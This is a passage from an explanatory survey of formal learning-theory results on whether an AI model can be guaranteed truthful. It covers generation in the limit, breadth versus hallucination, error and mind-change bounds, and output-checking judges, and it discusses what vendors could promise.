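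Agarwal's experiment illustrates the difference. It uses a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The verification method, interval bound propagation, uses the network's parameters to calculate a range that must contain all the outputs for a given range of inputs. It certified infinitely many inputs at once, in boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region. For boxes covering 64 percent or more, the result was inconclusive.

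Agarwal treats this shortfall as the gap that the theorem predicts, but it has more ordinary explanations. The method may overestimate the range of outputs, or the network may break the rule somewhere, since its accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95 percent. An exact solver could probably settle the question for such a small network.

### Programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide for every program whether it is truthful, but we may still be able to prove that one particular program is. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that allow such proofs. Developers would start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system would have it too.

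One of their designs works with any model that always finishes. A second program, the judge, checks each output before the user sees it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept, so the system's final output provably passes the judge's check whatever the model does. An AI agent that calls a model repeatedly until it reaches a goal may never finish, so Melo and colleagues would also limit the number of steps.

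The main difficulty with this design is defining the judge. A judge of truthfulness has to recognise true statements, so the design moves the learning problem from the assistant to the judge. This can help in mathematics, because a program can check a proof that it could not have found.

Kelly and Schulte prove that a program can sometimes refute a theory with certainty even though no program can derive all its predictions, and the theory predicts every observation. This is possible only if each observation can take infinitely many values. If observations can only be "true" or "false", a program that can refute such a theory can also derive everything it predicts. A judge may therefore need more than true-or-false labels, such as a proof attached to each answer, to check an assistant that knows more than the judge does.

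For the one-falsehood example with labelled data, we can build a judge that approves only statements already labelled "true", and make "I don't know" the default answer. If the labels are correct, we can prove before the assistant answers anything that it will never state a falsehood. But, like the sceptical rule, the assistant withholds true statements that have no label yet. If the judge can also approve unlabelled statements, the assistant can say more, but the proof no longer holds.

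## Settling for true statements instead of the whole truth

An assistant does not have to know everything that is true, as long as what it says is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can reach this much easier goal from positive data for every countable class of worlds, even one that fails Angluin's condition.

### The game and the algorithm

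As in Gold's set-up, an adversary picks a world from a list and supplies positive data, but the learner's task is different. After each item, the learner asserts a statement of its own, and nobody tells it whether that statement is true. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, everything it asserts is true and has not yet appeared in the data. Every world on the list must have infinitely many truths, or the learner could run out of new ones.

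The obvious method is to assert something from the first world on the list that fits the data. As in identification, this method can get stuck on a world that is too large.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to prefer smaller worlds. If two worlds fit the data and everything true in one is also true in the other, it is safer to assert statements from the smaller one, because they are true in both. The learner cannot simply pick the smallest world that fits, since an infinite list may contain ever smaller worlds and no smallest. Instead, at step t it does the following:

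1. Take the first t worlds on the list and discard those that conflict with the data.
2. Call a remaining world *critical* if everything true in it is also true in all the remaining worlds before it.
3. Choose the last critical world.
4. Assert the lowest-numbered statement that is true in this world and that neither the data nor the learner has stated before.

To see why this works, suppose the actual world W is number 20 on the list. Some truths of W may be false in some of the 19 earlier worlds, and the learner discards each of those worlds once it receives a truth that is false there. The earlier worlds that remain all contain every truth of W, so W is now critical and stays critical. Any critical world further down the list contains only truths of W. From that point on, which is step 20 at the earliest, the learner always chooses W or a world inside W, so its assertions are true without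 it needing to know which critical world is W.

In the one-falsehood example, with the worlds listed as W0, W1, W2 and so on, the algorithm might run like this:

| Statement shown | Worlds still considered | Last critical world | Learner asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W0 | W0 | s2 |
| s2 | W0 | W0 | s3 |
| s4 | W0 | W0 | s5 |
| s5 | W0, W3 | W3 | s6 |
| s6 | W0, W3 | W3 | s7 |
| s3 | W0 | W0 | s8 |

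From the fourth step on, the learner avoids s3 but never concludes that it is false. When s3 turns out to be true, the learner drops W3 and has lost nothing by avoiding s3.

Step 2 compares infinite sets, which no program can do in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version that compares only the first m statements of each world and raises m as it searches. This version only has to check whether a given statement is true in a given world. It does not conflict with Putnam's argument, because it assumes the learner has a list of worlds it can check, and no program can list all computable worlds.

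The theorem does not extend to every uncountable class. If any infinite set of statements could be the set of truths, an adversary could show one statement, wait for the learner's assertion, make that assertion false, and repeat. Some uncountable classes are still easy. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) gives an example that amounts to knowing that all even-numbered statements are true and knowing nothing about the odd-numbered ones, so the learner can assert even-numbered statements forever.

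### One error, at an unknown time

A simpler method than the full algorithm works for the one-falsehood example. The earlier assistant, which asserts s1, s2, s3 and so on in turn, makes at most one error. To generate in the limit, it only has to skip statements that have already appeared in the data. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) use the same class, with integers as the statements, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

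A buyer would also want to know when the error will be over. Li, Raman and Tewari distinguish three kinds of guarantee by what the answer may depend on:

- uniform generation: one number d holds for the whole class, and the learner makes no errors once it has seen d different truths;
- non-uniform generation: d may depend on the actual world, but not on the order of the data;
- generation in the limit: the number may depend on both.

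Uniform generation is impossible in the one-falsehood example. Suppose a vendor promises that an assistant will state no falsehoods after seeing a million different truths. We show it a million truths from W0 and wait for its next new assertion, say s2000000. The same million truths could have come from the world where s2000000 is the false statement, so the assistant breaks the promise in that world.

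Non-uniform generation is possible. In Wi, the assistant described above asserts the false statement by step i, so it makes no errors after i different truths. In W3 the error comes within three steps, but in W2000000 it may take two million. A user who does not know which world they are in cannot work out the step after which the assistant makes no more errors.

Li, Raman and Tewari give an exact test for uniform generation. The *closure* of the data is the set of statements that are true in every world that fits the data. A learner can generate uniformly if and only if, for some number d, any d different truths have an infinite closure. Once it has seen d different truths, the learner can keep asserting new statements from their closure without risking a falsehood. The one-falsehood example fails this test because every finite set of truths is its own closure, since any statement outside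 the set could be the false one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every finite class passes this test. Among the groups of worlds in the class that share only finitely many truths, let m be the largest number of truths that any group shares. Once the learner has seen m + 1 different truths, the worlds that still fit share more than m truths, so they must share infinitely many. For example, if either all statements are true or only the even-numbered ones are, the learner can safely assert even-numbered statements from the start. But no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to identify the world, because the first odd-numbered statement may come after them.

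Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that non-uniform generation is possible for every class of worlds that we can number. Their learner goes through the first t worlds, combines those that fit the data for as long as they share infinitely many truths, and asserts only statements that are true in all the combined worlds. But this requires more computing power than Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method. Suppose two worlds fit the data. If they share infinitely many truths, the learner should search for the next shared one. If they share only finitely many, that search may never end, so the learner should wait for the data to rule out one of the worlds. The learner cannot tell which case applies by checking statements one at a time, and Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no learner limited to such checks can generate non-uniformly for every pair of worlds.

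### Saying less and less

A learner that succeeds in this way may restrict itself to an ever smaller part of the truth. In the one-falsehood example, Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner avoids every statement among the first t − 1 that has not yet appeared. After a million steps in W0, it may be avoiding many thousands of true statements, and the range in which it avoids unseen statements keeps growing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw a similar pattern in their own algorithm, which makes false assertions at first and later may draw on shrinking subsets of the truth. They asked whether every successful method has to give up breadth in this way.

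*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most classes of worlds, a model trained on random data must hallucinate if it has breadth. A model has breadth if, as its training data grow, the probability that it can output every truth it has not yet seen approaches 1. The proof covers models for which we can determine whether a given statement is a possible output, which includes models that predict text one token at a time. If the possible outputs of such a model settled on exactly the truths, we could use the model to identify the world, which is impossible for most classes.

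A model fails this standard of breadth if it leaves out even a single truth. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no assistant can meet the corresponding standard in the one-falsehood example, but one can come close. Suppose an assistant can assert anything except the lowest-numbered statement that has not yet appeared. In W3, once s1 and s2 have appeared, it can assert all the truths and nothing else. In W0, it can never assert a falsehood, and it leaves out only one truth at a time.

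The loss can be much greater in other classes. In an example equivalent to one of Charikar and Pabbaraju's, a row of lamps extends endlessly in both directions. Either all the lamps work, or all those to the left of some point are broken and the rest work. If lamp 5 works, so does every lamp to its right. An assistant that asserts only what follows from the working lamps it has seen never makes an error. But if all the lamps work, it says nothing about infinitely many of those on the left, however long it has been learning.

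Allowing a few errors does not solve this problem. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that, in the lamp example, no assistant is certain to reach a point after which it could stop reading at any time and still go on to state all the remaining truths with only finitely many falsehoods. In the one-falsehood example, however, an assistant can do this by stating everything in order.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that labelled data remove the conflict. With examples of falsehoods as well as truths, a learner can achieve breadth without hallucination for every countable class of worlds. Like Karbasi and colleagues, they see this result as support for training on human feedback.

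### Half of the truths

If an assistant may leave out some truths, we can ask what share of all the truths it covers. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the truths in a fixed order and considers what share of the first n the assistant ever asserts. This share may rise and fall as n grows. The *lower density* is roughly the highest level that the share eventually stays above, and the *upper density* is the highest level it keeps returning to.

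The two can be far apart. Suppose an assistant alternates between asserting and skipping blocks of truths, and each block is 99 times as long as all the earlier blocks combined. The share of truths asserted so far is then at least 99 percent at the end of every asserted block and at most 1 percent at the end of every skipped block.

Kleinberg and Wei proved that for every class of worlds we can number, some learner generates in the limit with a lower density of at least one half. They also proved that no higher figure is possible in general. The missing half does not come from ignorance about the world, because the limit applies even if the learner knows from the start what is true. Each assertion must be new, and the stream can keep showing the first truth in the order that has not yet come up. The learner and the stream then take turns, and the stream gets at least every other truth. (The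 stream must eventually show the learner's assertions too, but it can do so rarely enough not to affect the share.)

The result is encouraging because it shows that a truthful assistant's coverage need not fall towards zero. However, an assistant can cover a large share of the truths and still omit a whole subject. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls a large region with few assertions a *sparse hole*. For example, if the truths are numbered, an assistant could assert all of them except the ten after number 10^10, the eleven after number 10^11, and so on. Its lower density would be 1, but the gaps would grow without limit.

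A stricter measure, *lower Banach density*, therefore covers all large stretches of truths, not only those that begin with the first. It is zero for the assistant with the growing gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) adds that a single ranking cannot capture every relationship between statements, and considers regions of related texts in the high-dimensional spaces where language models represent them. For an assistant, such a region might be a rare disease or a minor language, and good coverage elsewhere would not help a user who asked about it.

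Coverage also depends on whether the assistant may keep making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of coverage and error rate, some class allows that combination but no stricter one.

### The number of examples and the memory required

Generation in the limit sets no bound on how many examples a learner needs. In another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) study this number for standard classes of formal languages. They find that it is already infeasibly large for regular languages, which a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise, and for context-free languages, whose grammars allow phrases to nest inside one another. It is also infeasibly large for some narrower classes.

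A small example shows how the number can become so large. Suppose the statements are strings of the letters a and b, and there are two possible worlds. All strings of up to 100 letters are true in both worlds. Longer strings are true in one world if they begin with a, and in the other if they begin with b. A machine with about 200 states can recognise the truths of either world. But the worlds share about 2.5 × 10^30 truths, and these may all come first in the stream. If a learner is guaranteed to be right after a fixed number of examples, that number must be at least as large.

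If two possible worlds share finitely many truths, the learner has to see one more truth than they share. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points out that no program can compute the size of the overlap between two context-free languages in general, so for these languages we may not be able to calculate how many truths the learner has to see.

These are worst cases. In the example with strings, a single true string of more than 100 letters is enough to answer the question, and ordinary data might include one early on. The results show that a vendor cannot derive a practical deadline from the general theorem alone, but we cannot infer from them how many examples an assistant needs to learn from real text.

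Limited memory can hinder generation less than identification. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* considers learners that keep only a limited number of past examples, or only their previous guess. In the earlier example of three worlds, where the truths are the multiples of 3 together with 1, with 2, or with both, a learner that remembers only its current conjecture cannot always identify the world. Generation is easy, however, because the multiples of 3 are true in all three worlds. The learner can always assert the next multiple of 3 above both its previous assertion and the latest example, so each assertion is new.

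A learner with no memory can fail. Suppose the truths are either the odd-numbered statements or s1 together with the even-numbered ones. Each time the stream repeats s1, the learner must respond with the same assertion, which is false in one of the two worlds. If it remembered its previous assertion, it could avoid this problem by continuing with odd or even numbers as before.

### Avoiding harmful statements

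Developers also want assistants to withhold some true information, such as how to make a weapon. Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2026) study "safe" generation, in which the learner must also avoid a set of harmful statements.

A learner that must find out from examples what is harmful can face the same difficulty as in identification. Suppose there are infinitely many topics with infinitely many true statements each, and either every topic is harmful or all but one are. The learner sees only examples of harmful statements. It must settle on asserting harmless truths if there are any, and on silence if there are none. No learner can succeed, because this is the one-falsehood problem with positive data, with topics in place of statements.

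As with statements, the problem can be solved if we know that exactly one topic is the exception. A learner that may stay silent even when harmless truths exist is also safe, but it may be useless.

### When the user chooses the question

So far the learner has chosen what to assert, but an assistant has to respond to what users ask. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to prompts. At each step, the adversary also gives the learner the beginning of a statement, and the learner must complete it into a true statement that has not yet appeared. Their algorithm still works if every prompt has arbitrarily long true completions in every world on the list, even for prompts that no earlier example began with. A request such as "tell me something about lamps" is open-ended in roughly this sense.

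If the learner can also determine whether a world contains any new completion of a prompt, each prompt needs only one new true completion in the actual world. This requirement allows narrower questions, but the data must still eventually include every true completion, and therefore an answer to each question.

Prompts make it harder to guarantee success by a fixed time. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, there are two possible worlds, and every string that begins with *a* is true in both. A string that begins with *b* is true in one world if its length is odd and in the other if its length is even. After any number of examples that begin with *a*, the learner can only guess how to complete the prompt *b*. Similarly, an assistant that has read only about history can only guess when it gets its first question about chemistry.

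Li, Raman and Tewari require accuracy on a prompt only after enough examples of that same prompt. Even with this requirement, they find two worlds for which no fixed number of examples is enough. For each n above 1, there is a prompt for which exactly n responses are correct in both worlds, and the worlds disagree about every other response. The construction needs infinitely many prompts, because with finitely many, a fixed number of examples is enough for every finite class.

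Questions with only one right answer are harder still. Suppose users ask whether particular lamps work, and the assistant must answer yes or no. Preferring smaller worlds no longer helps, because every question has exactly one right answer in each world, so one world's right answers can't be a proper subset of another's. To be right about every question from some step on, the assistant must in effect identify the world.

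With positive data, this is impossible in the one-falsehood example. The kind of stream that defeats every learner trying to identify the world also works here, if we keep asking about each withheld statement until the assistant calls it false. All the statements are in fact true, so the assistant gives infinitely many wrong answers. An assistant that always says "true" avoids these errors, but in W3 it answers wrongly every time someone asks about s3. The limit of one error held only because no question was repeated.

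The assistant regains much of what it lost if it is allowed to say "I don't know." It can call every statement true except the lowest-numbered one that has not yet appeared, and decline to answer about that one. In W3, it makes no errors once s1 and s2 have appeared, whatever users ask. In W0, it never makes an error and declines to answer about only one statement at a time.

The same idea works for every class of worlds that we can number, if the assistant has enough computing power to find the last critical world. The assistant calls a statement true if it has appeared in the data or is true in that world, and otherwise says "I don't know". From some step on, it never answers a question falsely. But Kleinberg and Wei's guarantee of one half does not carry over, because it counts statements that the learner chose to make over an unlimited time, while users may ask mostly about what the assistant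 leaves out. In the example with lamps in both directions, someone who always asks about lamps far enough to the left will only ever get "I don't know".

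## Counting errors: changes of mind, mistakes and error rates

An assistant that is certain to reach the truth eventually may state any number of falsehoods first. A guarantee can limit how often the assistant changes its answer, how many falsehoods it states, or what share of its statements are false. A limit on one of these may not keep the others low. If the first white raven is the millionth bird observed, the bold rule changes its answer only once but gives 999,999 false answers.

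### Changes of mind

Putnam's 1965 idea of trial and error also applies to yes-or-no questions, where a program may change its answer a finite number of times before settling on the right one. For example, to find out whether a program ever finishes, we can answer "no", run it, and switch to "yes" if it finishes. No program always gets this right with its first answer, but one change of mind is enough.

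Learning theorists count changes of mind in the same way for a learner that receives data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure that shows how many changes a class of worlds requires. It gives each world a rank:

1. Find every world that some finite stretch of data would prove to be the actual one. These worlds have rank 0. Remove them from the class.
2. Find every world that finite data would prove if only the remaining worlds were possible. These have rank 1. Remove them too.
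3. Continue with ranks 2, 3 and so on until no worlds are left, or until finite data could prove none of those that remain.

A learner can identify the actual world with at most n changes of mind if and only if this procedure removes every world and the highest rank is at most n.

In the one-falsehood example with labelled data, a "false" label on s3 proves W3, so W3 has rank 0, as does every other world with a false statement. No finite number of "true" labels proves W0 while those worlds remain, but once they are removed, W0 is the only world left and gets rank 1. One change of mind is therefore enough, and no reliable learner can guarantee fewer. If up to two statements may be false, the worlds with two falsehoods have rank 0, those with one have rank 1, and W0 has rank 2.

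To stay within the limit, a learner waits until one world ranks higher than all the others that fit the data, then conjectures that world. If the data later refute it, every world that still fits has a lower rank, so each new conjecture ranks lower than the last. No learner can do better. Suppose the data come from a world of the highest rank until the learner conjectures it. The data so far also fit another world whose rank is at most one lower, so they could continue from that world and force the learner to change its mind. The same can happen again at each step down to rank 0.

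In the one-falsehood example, the procedure removes nothing when given positive data, because every finite set of truths fits more than one world. This agrees with the earlier result that no learner can identify the world from positive data.

If a reliable learner has a limit on its changes of mind, its conjecture must be correct once it has made all the changes allowed. Convergence alone does not give users this assurance. In the example with labelled data, the learner reaches its limit when a "false" label makes it give up W0.

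The limit on changes of mind also answers much of Salmon's objection that a reliable learner may begin with any amount of nonsense. Until a "false" label arrives, a learner allowed only one change can conjecture only W0 or make no conjecture. If it conjectured W7 and the labels continued to be "true", it would eventually have to switch to W0, and it might then have to change again after a "false" label.

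The encyclopedia also has an example from particle physics, in which a learner observes reactions among n kinds of particles and looks for conservation laws, such as the conservation of electric charge. The learner always conjectures laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. It needs at most n changes of mind, because there can be at most n independent laws and each change reduces the number in its conjecture.

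### A limit that depends on the data

For some classes, no fixed number of changes of mind is enough, but the first item of data sets a limit. In the row of lamps where every ith lamp works, the learner conjectures the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the first working lamp it sees is number 12, its first conjecture is 12, and each new conjecture must divide the one before. The longest sequences, such as 12, 6, 3, 1, contain three changes, because 12 is a product of three primes (2 × 2 × 3). If the first lamp is number 1,024 (2¹⁰), there may be ten changes. Since the first lamp can have any number, nobody can state a limit before seeing it.

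A different learner would not help. The world with spacing 1 has rank 0, because lamp 1 works in no other world. Worlds with a prime spacing have rank 1, and in general a world's rank is the number of prime factors of its spacing, counting repeats. Every world has a finite rank, but there is no highest rank.

In 1993 Rusins Freivalds and Carl Smith proposed measuring such problems with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number. The learner starts a counter at ω and must lower it with every change of mind. The first change can lower the counter to any whole number, but after that only finitely many changes remain. In the lamp example, the learner sets the counter to 3 when lamp 12 appears.

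Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999), in *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification*, describe such a bound as a measure of how much a learner must keep revising its estimate of the changes still to come. Larger ordinals allow more revisions. Suppose a second row of lamps either has its own spacing or contains no working lamps. After seeing lamp 12 in the first row, the learner knows that it will change its mind at most three times while the second row stays dark. If a lamp lights up in the second row, the learner needs a new limit. The counter for this problem starts at ω + ω and falls to ω + 3 when lamp 12 appears. Luo and Schulte, in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, extended the ranking theorem to all such bounds for learners with unlimited computing power.

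If an assistant has an ordinal bound of ω, its vendor cannot state a finite limit in the contract, but can announce one as soon as the assistant has seen its first data.

### Abandoning a true answer

Some changes of mind do more harm than others. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguish changes from a falsehood to the truth, from one falsehood to another, and from the truth to a falsehood. They call the last kind *regressive*.

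Regressive changes matter most to a user who has acted on an answer. Suppose an assistant correctly reports that lamp 7 is faulty, and a technician orders a replacement. If the assistant then says the faulty lamp is lamp 9, the technician may cancel the right order. A change from a falsehood to the truth at least gives the technician a chance to correct a mistake.

A learner can change its mind often without giving up a correct conjecture. In the one-falsehood example with labelled data, suppose a learner conjectures that the lowest-numbered statement without a label is false, and switches to W0 after labels have refuted a hundred such conjectures. It may change its mind 101 times, but none of these changes is regressive because it gives up a conjecture only when a label refutes it. The learner that conjectures W7 too early may change its mind only twice, but if s7 is false, the first of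 those changes is regressive.

Users who do not know the truth cannot tell which changes are regressive. But a reliable learner that abandons a true answer must eventually return to it, so every regressive change leads to a return that users can see. If a reliable assistant is guaranteed never to return to an answer it has discarded, it therefore never makes a regressive change. Users can check for such returns without knowing the truth.

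A larger sample can lower the probability that a statistical method gives a true answer. In the encyclopedia's example, a method has a 90 percent chance of correctly recognising an effective vaccine in a trial with 1,000 patients, but only an 80 percent chance in a trial with 1,500. Genin found that common statistical methods can get worse in this way. In many situations, other methods can keep every such drop below a chosen threshold.

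### When false answers are certain to stop

An assistant that gets a new question each time may have no single conjecture to revise, so counting its false answers makes more sense. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) asks when a learner can guarantee only finitely many false answers. In each round, the learner receives a question, answers "true" or "false", and then sees the correct answer. The limit on errors may depend on the actual world, but not on the questions or their order.

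If we can number the worlds, the learner can again follow the first one that fits the labels. It makes at most i − 1 errors in world number i, because each error rules out an earlier world. Some classes that we cannot number are also easy. On a poster about the same work, Lu (2024) gives an example much like the one-falsehood problem, in which exactly one real number has some property. The learner answers "no" about every number until it makes its only error.

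Lu's exact condition uses the *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. The dimension of a class is the largest number of errors that an opponent can force on every learner by choosing each question and its label in response to the learner's behaviour. The one-falsehood class has dimension 1. Lu proves that a learner can guarantee finitely many errors in every world if and only if the class is a countable union of classes that each have finite dimension.

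Lu's learner runs the best method for each of these smaller classes side by side. For each question, it adds each method's position in the list to the number of errors that method would have made so far, and follows the method with the lowest total. If the actual world belongs to the kth class, which has dimension d, the learner makes at most (d + k)² errors, or 25 when k = 3 and d = 2.

Lu's threshold examples show that whether a learner can guarantee finitely many errors may depend on which thresholds are possible. Suppose users ask whether doses of a drug are toxic, and every dose from some threshold upwards is toxic. If the threshold must be a ratio of whole numbers, the learner can guarantee finitely many errors, although no single limit on the number of errors holds for all thresholds. If the threshold can be any real number, an opponent can keep asking about doses between the highest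 known safe dose and the lowest known toxic one, and make the learner wrong every time.

Even if the doses are random, no learner can guarantee that its errors will stop, but they can become very rare. If all doses in a range are equally likely and the learner places the threshold midway between the nearest known safe and toxic doses, the chance of an error after n questions is about 1/(2n). This adds up to about seven errors in the first million questions. An assistant like this fails Lu's test, but most users would prefer it to one that makes a billion errors before it stops making them.

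The guarantee of finitely many errors also fails if the actual world lies outside the class. Lu shows that a learner can still limit its expected errors over T questions to the number it would make by answering according to any given world in the class, plus an excess that grows roughly with √T. No learner can make the excess grow more slowly, even if the class contains only two worlds.

### The number of errors and the time of the last one

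Lu's learner finds out after every answer whether it was right. In the generation game, the learner asserts new statements and receives only positive data, and nobody tells it which assertions were false. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) shows that it can still make very few errors.

Their simplest example has two worlds that share n truths. If the stream begins with the shared truths, the learner can safely assert shared truths too until the stream has shown them all. It then has to guess which world is the actual one. The next item shows which world it is, so the learner makes at most one error, but that error can come as late as step n + 1. In the earlier example of two worlds with strings of letters, an assistant might state its only falsehood after 2.5 × 10^30 examples.

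For any finite class, Kleinberg and colleagues use an algorithm that gives each world a weight:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every world.
2. For each statement that has not yet appeared, add up the weights of the worlds in which it is true. Assert the statement with the highest total.
3. When the next truth arrives, set the weight of every world in which it is false to 0.
4. Double the weight of every other world in which the learner's assertion was false, and return to step 2.

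A world in which the learner has already stated three falsehoods counts eight times as much as it did at the start, so the learner is more likely to choose statements that are true in that world.

Suppose there are four worlds, A to D. Statement p is true in A and B, q in C and D, r only in C, and t only in D. Each world also has endless truths of its own. If D is the actual world, the weights could develop like this:

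| Learner asserts | Next truth shown | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| p | q | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| r | t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The learner could have asserted the truth that arrives next, but chose a statement with at least as much weight behind it. The doubling in step 4 therefore adds no more weight than step 3 removes, so the total weight never rises. If there are N worlds, the weight of the actual world can never exceed N. That weight doubles with every error, so the learner makes at most log2 N errors. For 1,000 worlds, the limit is nine errors.

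Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, for every N, some class of N worlds forces this many errors on any learner. The table shows their construction for four worlds. For finite classes, the same algorithm guarantees that the last error comes as early as possible, so limiting the number of errors does not delay the last one.

A version of the algorithm tolerates false items in the data. When a world conflicts with an item, the algorithm reduces that world's weight instead of setting it to 0. If there are N worlds and M items are false, the learner makes at most 2(M + log2 N) errors. With 1,000 worlds and five false items, that is at most 29 errors.

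If the list of worlds is infinite, the algorithm gives world number i a starting weight of 1/i² and doubles the number of worlds it considers at each step. It makes at most 3 log2 i + 0.72 errors in world i, or 30 in world 1,000. If we list the worlds from shortest description to longest, the limit is roughly three errors per bit of description. A guarantee of finitely many errors may therefore be of little use, since the limit for a world that takes a billion bits to describe is about three billion errors.

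For infinite classes, keeping the number of errors low can delay the last error. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a class in which world 1 contains a first block of truths, world 2 contains the first two blocks, and so on. Each world also has infinitely many private truths, which are false in all the others. When the stream has shown exactly the first k blocks, the learner can reasonably assert either a private truth of world k or a statement from block k + 1, which is true in every later world but false in world k.

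Charikar and Pabbaraju's non-uniform learner limits how late the last error can come in each world. A learner that stays within a constant factor of those limits when the blocks grow quickly must choose the private truth each time, so it makes at least i − 1 errors in world i.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked proofs about language generation, worked out this trade-off exactly. If the blocks contain 10, 100, 1,000 truths and so on, the figures for world 5 are:

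| Learner's choice after every block | Largest number of errors | Different truths needed before errors are certain to be over |
|---|---|---|
| private truth | 4 | 11,111 |
| statement from the next block | 1 | 111,111 |

A learner can also mix the two options. Li and Zhang prove that no learner can improve on one of any mixture's limits without making another worse. For infinite classes in general, the best combinations of the two limits are still unknown.

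### Errors that never stop but become rare

A guarantee can also limit the share of errors without limiting their total number. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* calls a rate of β achievable if, for every number greater than β, the share of false outputs so far eventually stays below that number. Even a rate of 0 allows endless errors. An assistant that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a rate of 0, and it makes 20 errors in the first million steps.

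The paper describes a class for which a learner can achieve an error rate of 0 but cannot guarantee that its errors will stop. The statements are placed along a path that forks at every junction, with one statement at the first junction, two at each possible second junction, three at each possible third one, and so on. The true statements are those along one endless route.

Once one statement at a junction has appeared, the learner knows that the others there are also true and can assert them. After all of them have appeared, the learner has to guess which way the route continues, and the stream can always go the other way, which causes one error per junction. Later junctions have more statements, so the learner makes at most 1,413 errors in the first million steps, or 0.14 percent.

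For every error rate above 0, the paper constructs a class on which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. For example, there is a class on which a learner can achieve an error rate of 30 percent but not 29 percent. The extreme case in this hierarchy is the earlier class, where any infinite set of statements may be the set of truths and every output may be false.

The hierarchy concerns only uncountable classes, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner makes finitely many errors in any class whose members we can number. The worlds that a program or a finite text can describe form a countable class, so endless errors become unavoidable only if we also allow worlds with no finite description. In the forking path example, these are routes whose turns follow no rule. The closest practical equivalent is a supply of facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If we allow only worlds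 with finite descriptions, the number of errors is finite but may still be in the billions.

A long-run error rate has two weaknesses as a guarantee. An assistant that states only falsehoods for its first billion steps can still achieve a rate of 0. An assistant can also lower its rate by repeating one true statement. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* therefore also considers learners that may not repeat themselves, and finds a strict hierarchy for them too.

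In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) ask whether letting a learner make infinitely many errors has any benefit for countable classes, where a learner can avoid this. They find that it can increase the share of the truths that the learner ever asserts, but only if the stream permanently withholds many truths.

On most steps, the learner makes assertions that are all true from some point on. At increasingly rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, it asserts the next new statement on a list of all statements, true or not. The share of errors still falls to zero, and the learner eventually asserts every truth the stream withholds. If the stream shows only 10 percent of the truths, this learner covers at least 90 percent of them, while a learner that must eventually stop making errors can in general guarantee only 5 percent. If the stream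 shows every truth, guaranteed coverage is still limited to half, even if the learner may keep making errors forever.

The extra coverage would be of little use to anyone relying on the assistant. The learner tries only 19 statements from the list in the first million steps, and users cannot tell these guesses from its other assertions.

### Choosing what to count

The right count depends on what users do with the answers and on whether they could detect a breach:

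| What the guarantee limits | Suitable use | Can finite data reveal a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| changes of mind | one answer that people build on, such as a diagnosis | yes, without labels |
| returns to a discarded answer | decisions that are costly to reverse | yes, without labels |
| total number of falsehoods | many separate outputs, each with a similar cost if false | yes, with labels |
| time of the last falsehood | users who will stop checking at a fixed point | yes, with labels |
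| long-run share of falsehoods | endless new questions, where single errors are cheap | no |

For example, a hospital that bases treatment on an assistant's diagnosis should care about how often the diagnosis changes. A company that uses an assistant to suggest thousands of chemical compounds for testing should care about the total number of bad suggestions, because it loses about the same amount on each one.

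If a vendor promises at most nine falsehoods, a tenth "false" label proves a breach. But a promise that at most 1 percent of statements will be false in the long run is compatible with any finite record, however bad. A rate is enforceable only if the contract applies it to a definite period, such as the statements an agency checks each month. Vought's rules for federal contracts could include a rate of this kind.

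These counts are unsuitable if a single falsehood could be disastrous. If the statements in the one-falsehood example are about the brakes of different trains, the assistant's only error could be saying that the one faulty brake works. A railway would be better off with an assistant that says "I don't know" about every uninspected brake.

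## Choosing a weaker form of convergence

Identification in the limit is one of several standards we could set for a learner. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, contrasts it with uniform convergence, which requires the learner to be right in every possible world after some fixed amount of data. No method converges uniformly in the raven problem, but the bold rule identifies the answer in the limit. Lin concludes that a justified method must meet the highest standard that any method can meet for the problem. So if identification is impossible too, we should look for the next best standard. The weaker standards range from giving users almost as much as identification would to giving them almost nothing.

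### Changing programs and permitted exceptions

A computable learner usually outputs its conjecture as a program, and different programs can describe the same world. *Behaviourally correct* learning requires every conjecture to be correct from some step on, but lets the learner switch to a different correct program at each step.

In 1983 John Case and Carl Smith proved that computable learners can learn more if their conjectures must eventually all be correct but need not settle on one program. Suppose the data are an endless row of whole numbers and, from some point on, every number is the code of a program that prints the whole row. A learner can always conjecture the program encoded by the latest number. Its conjectures will eventually all be correct, though they may all be different programs. But for any computable learner, there is some row of this kind on which it never settles on a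 single correct program.

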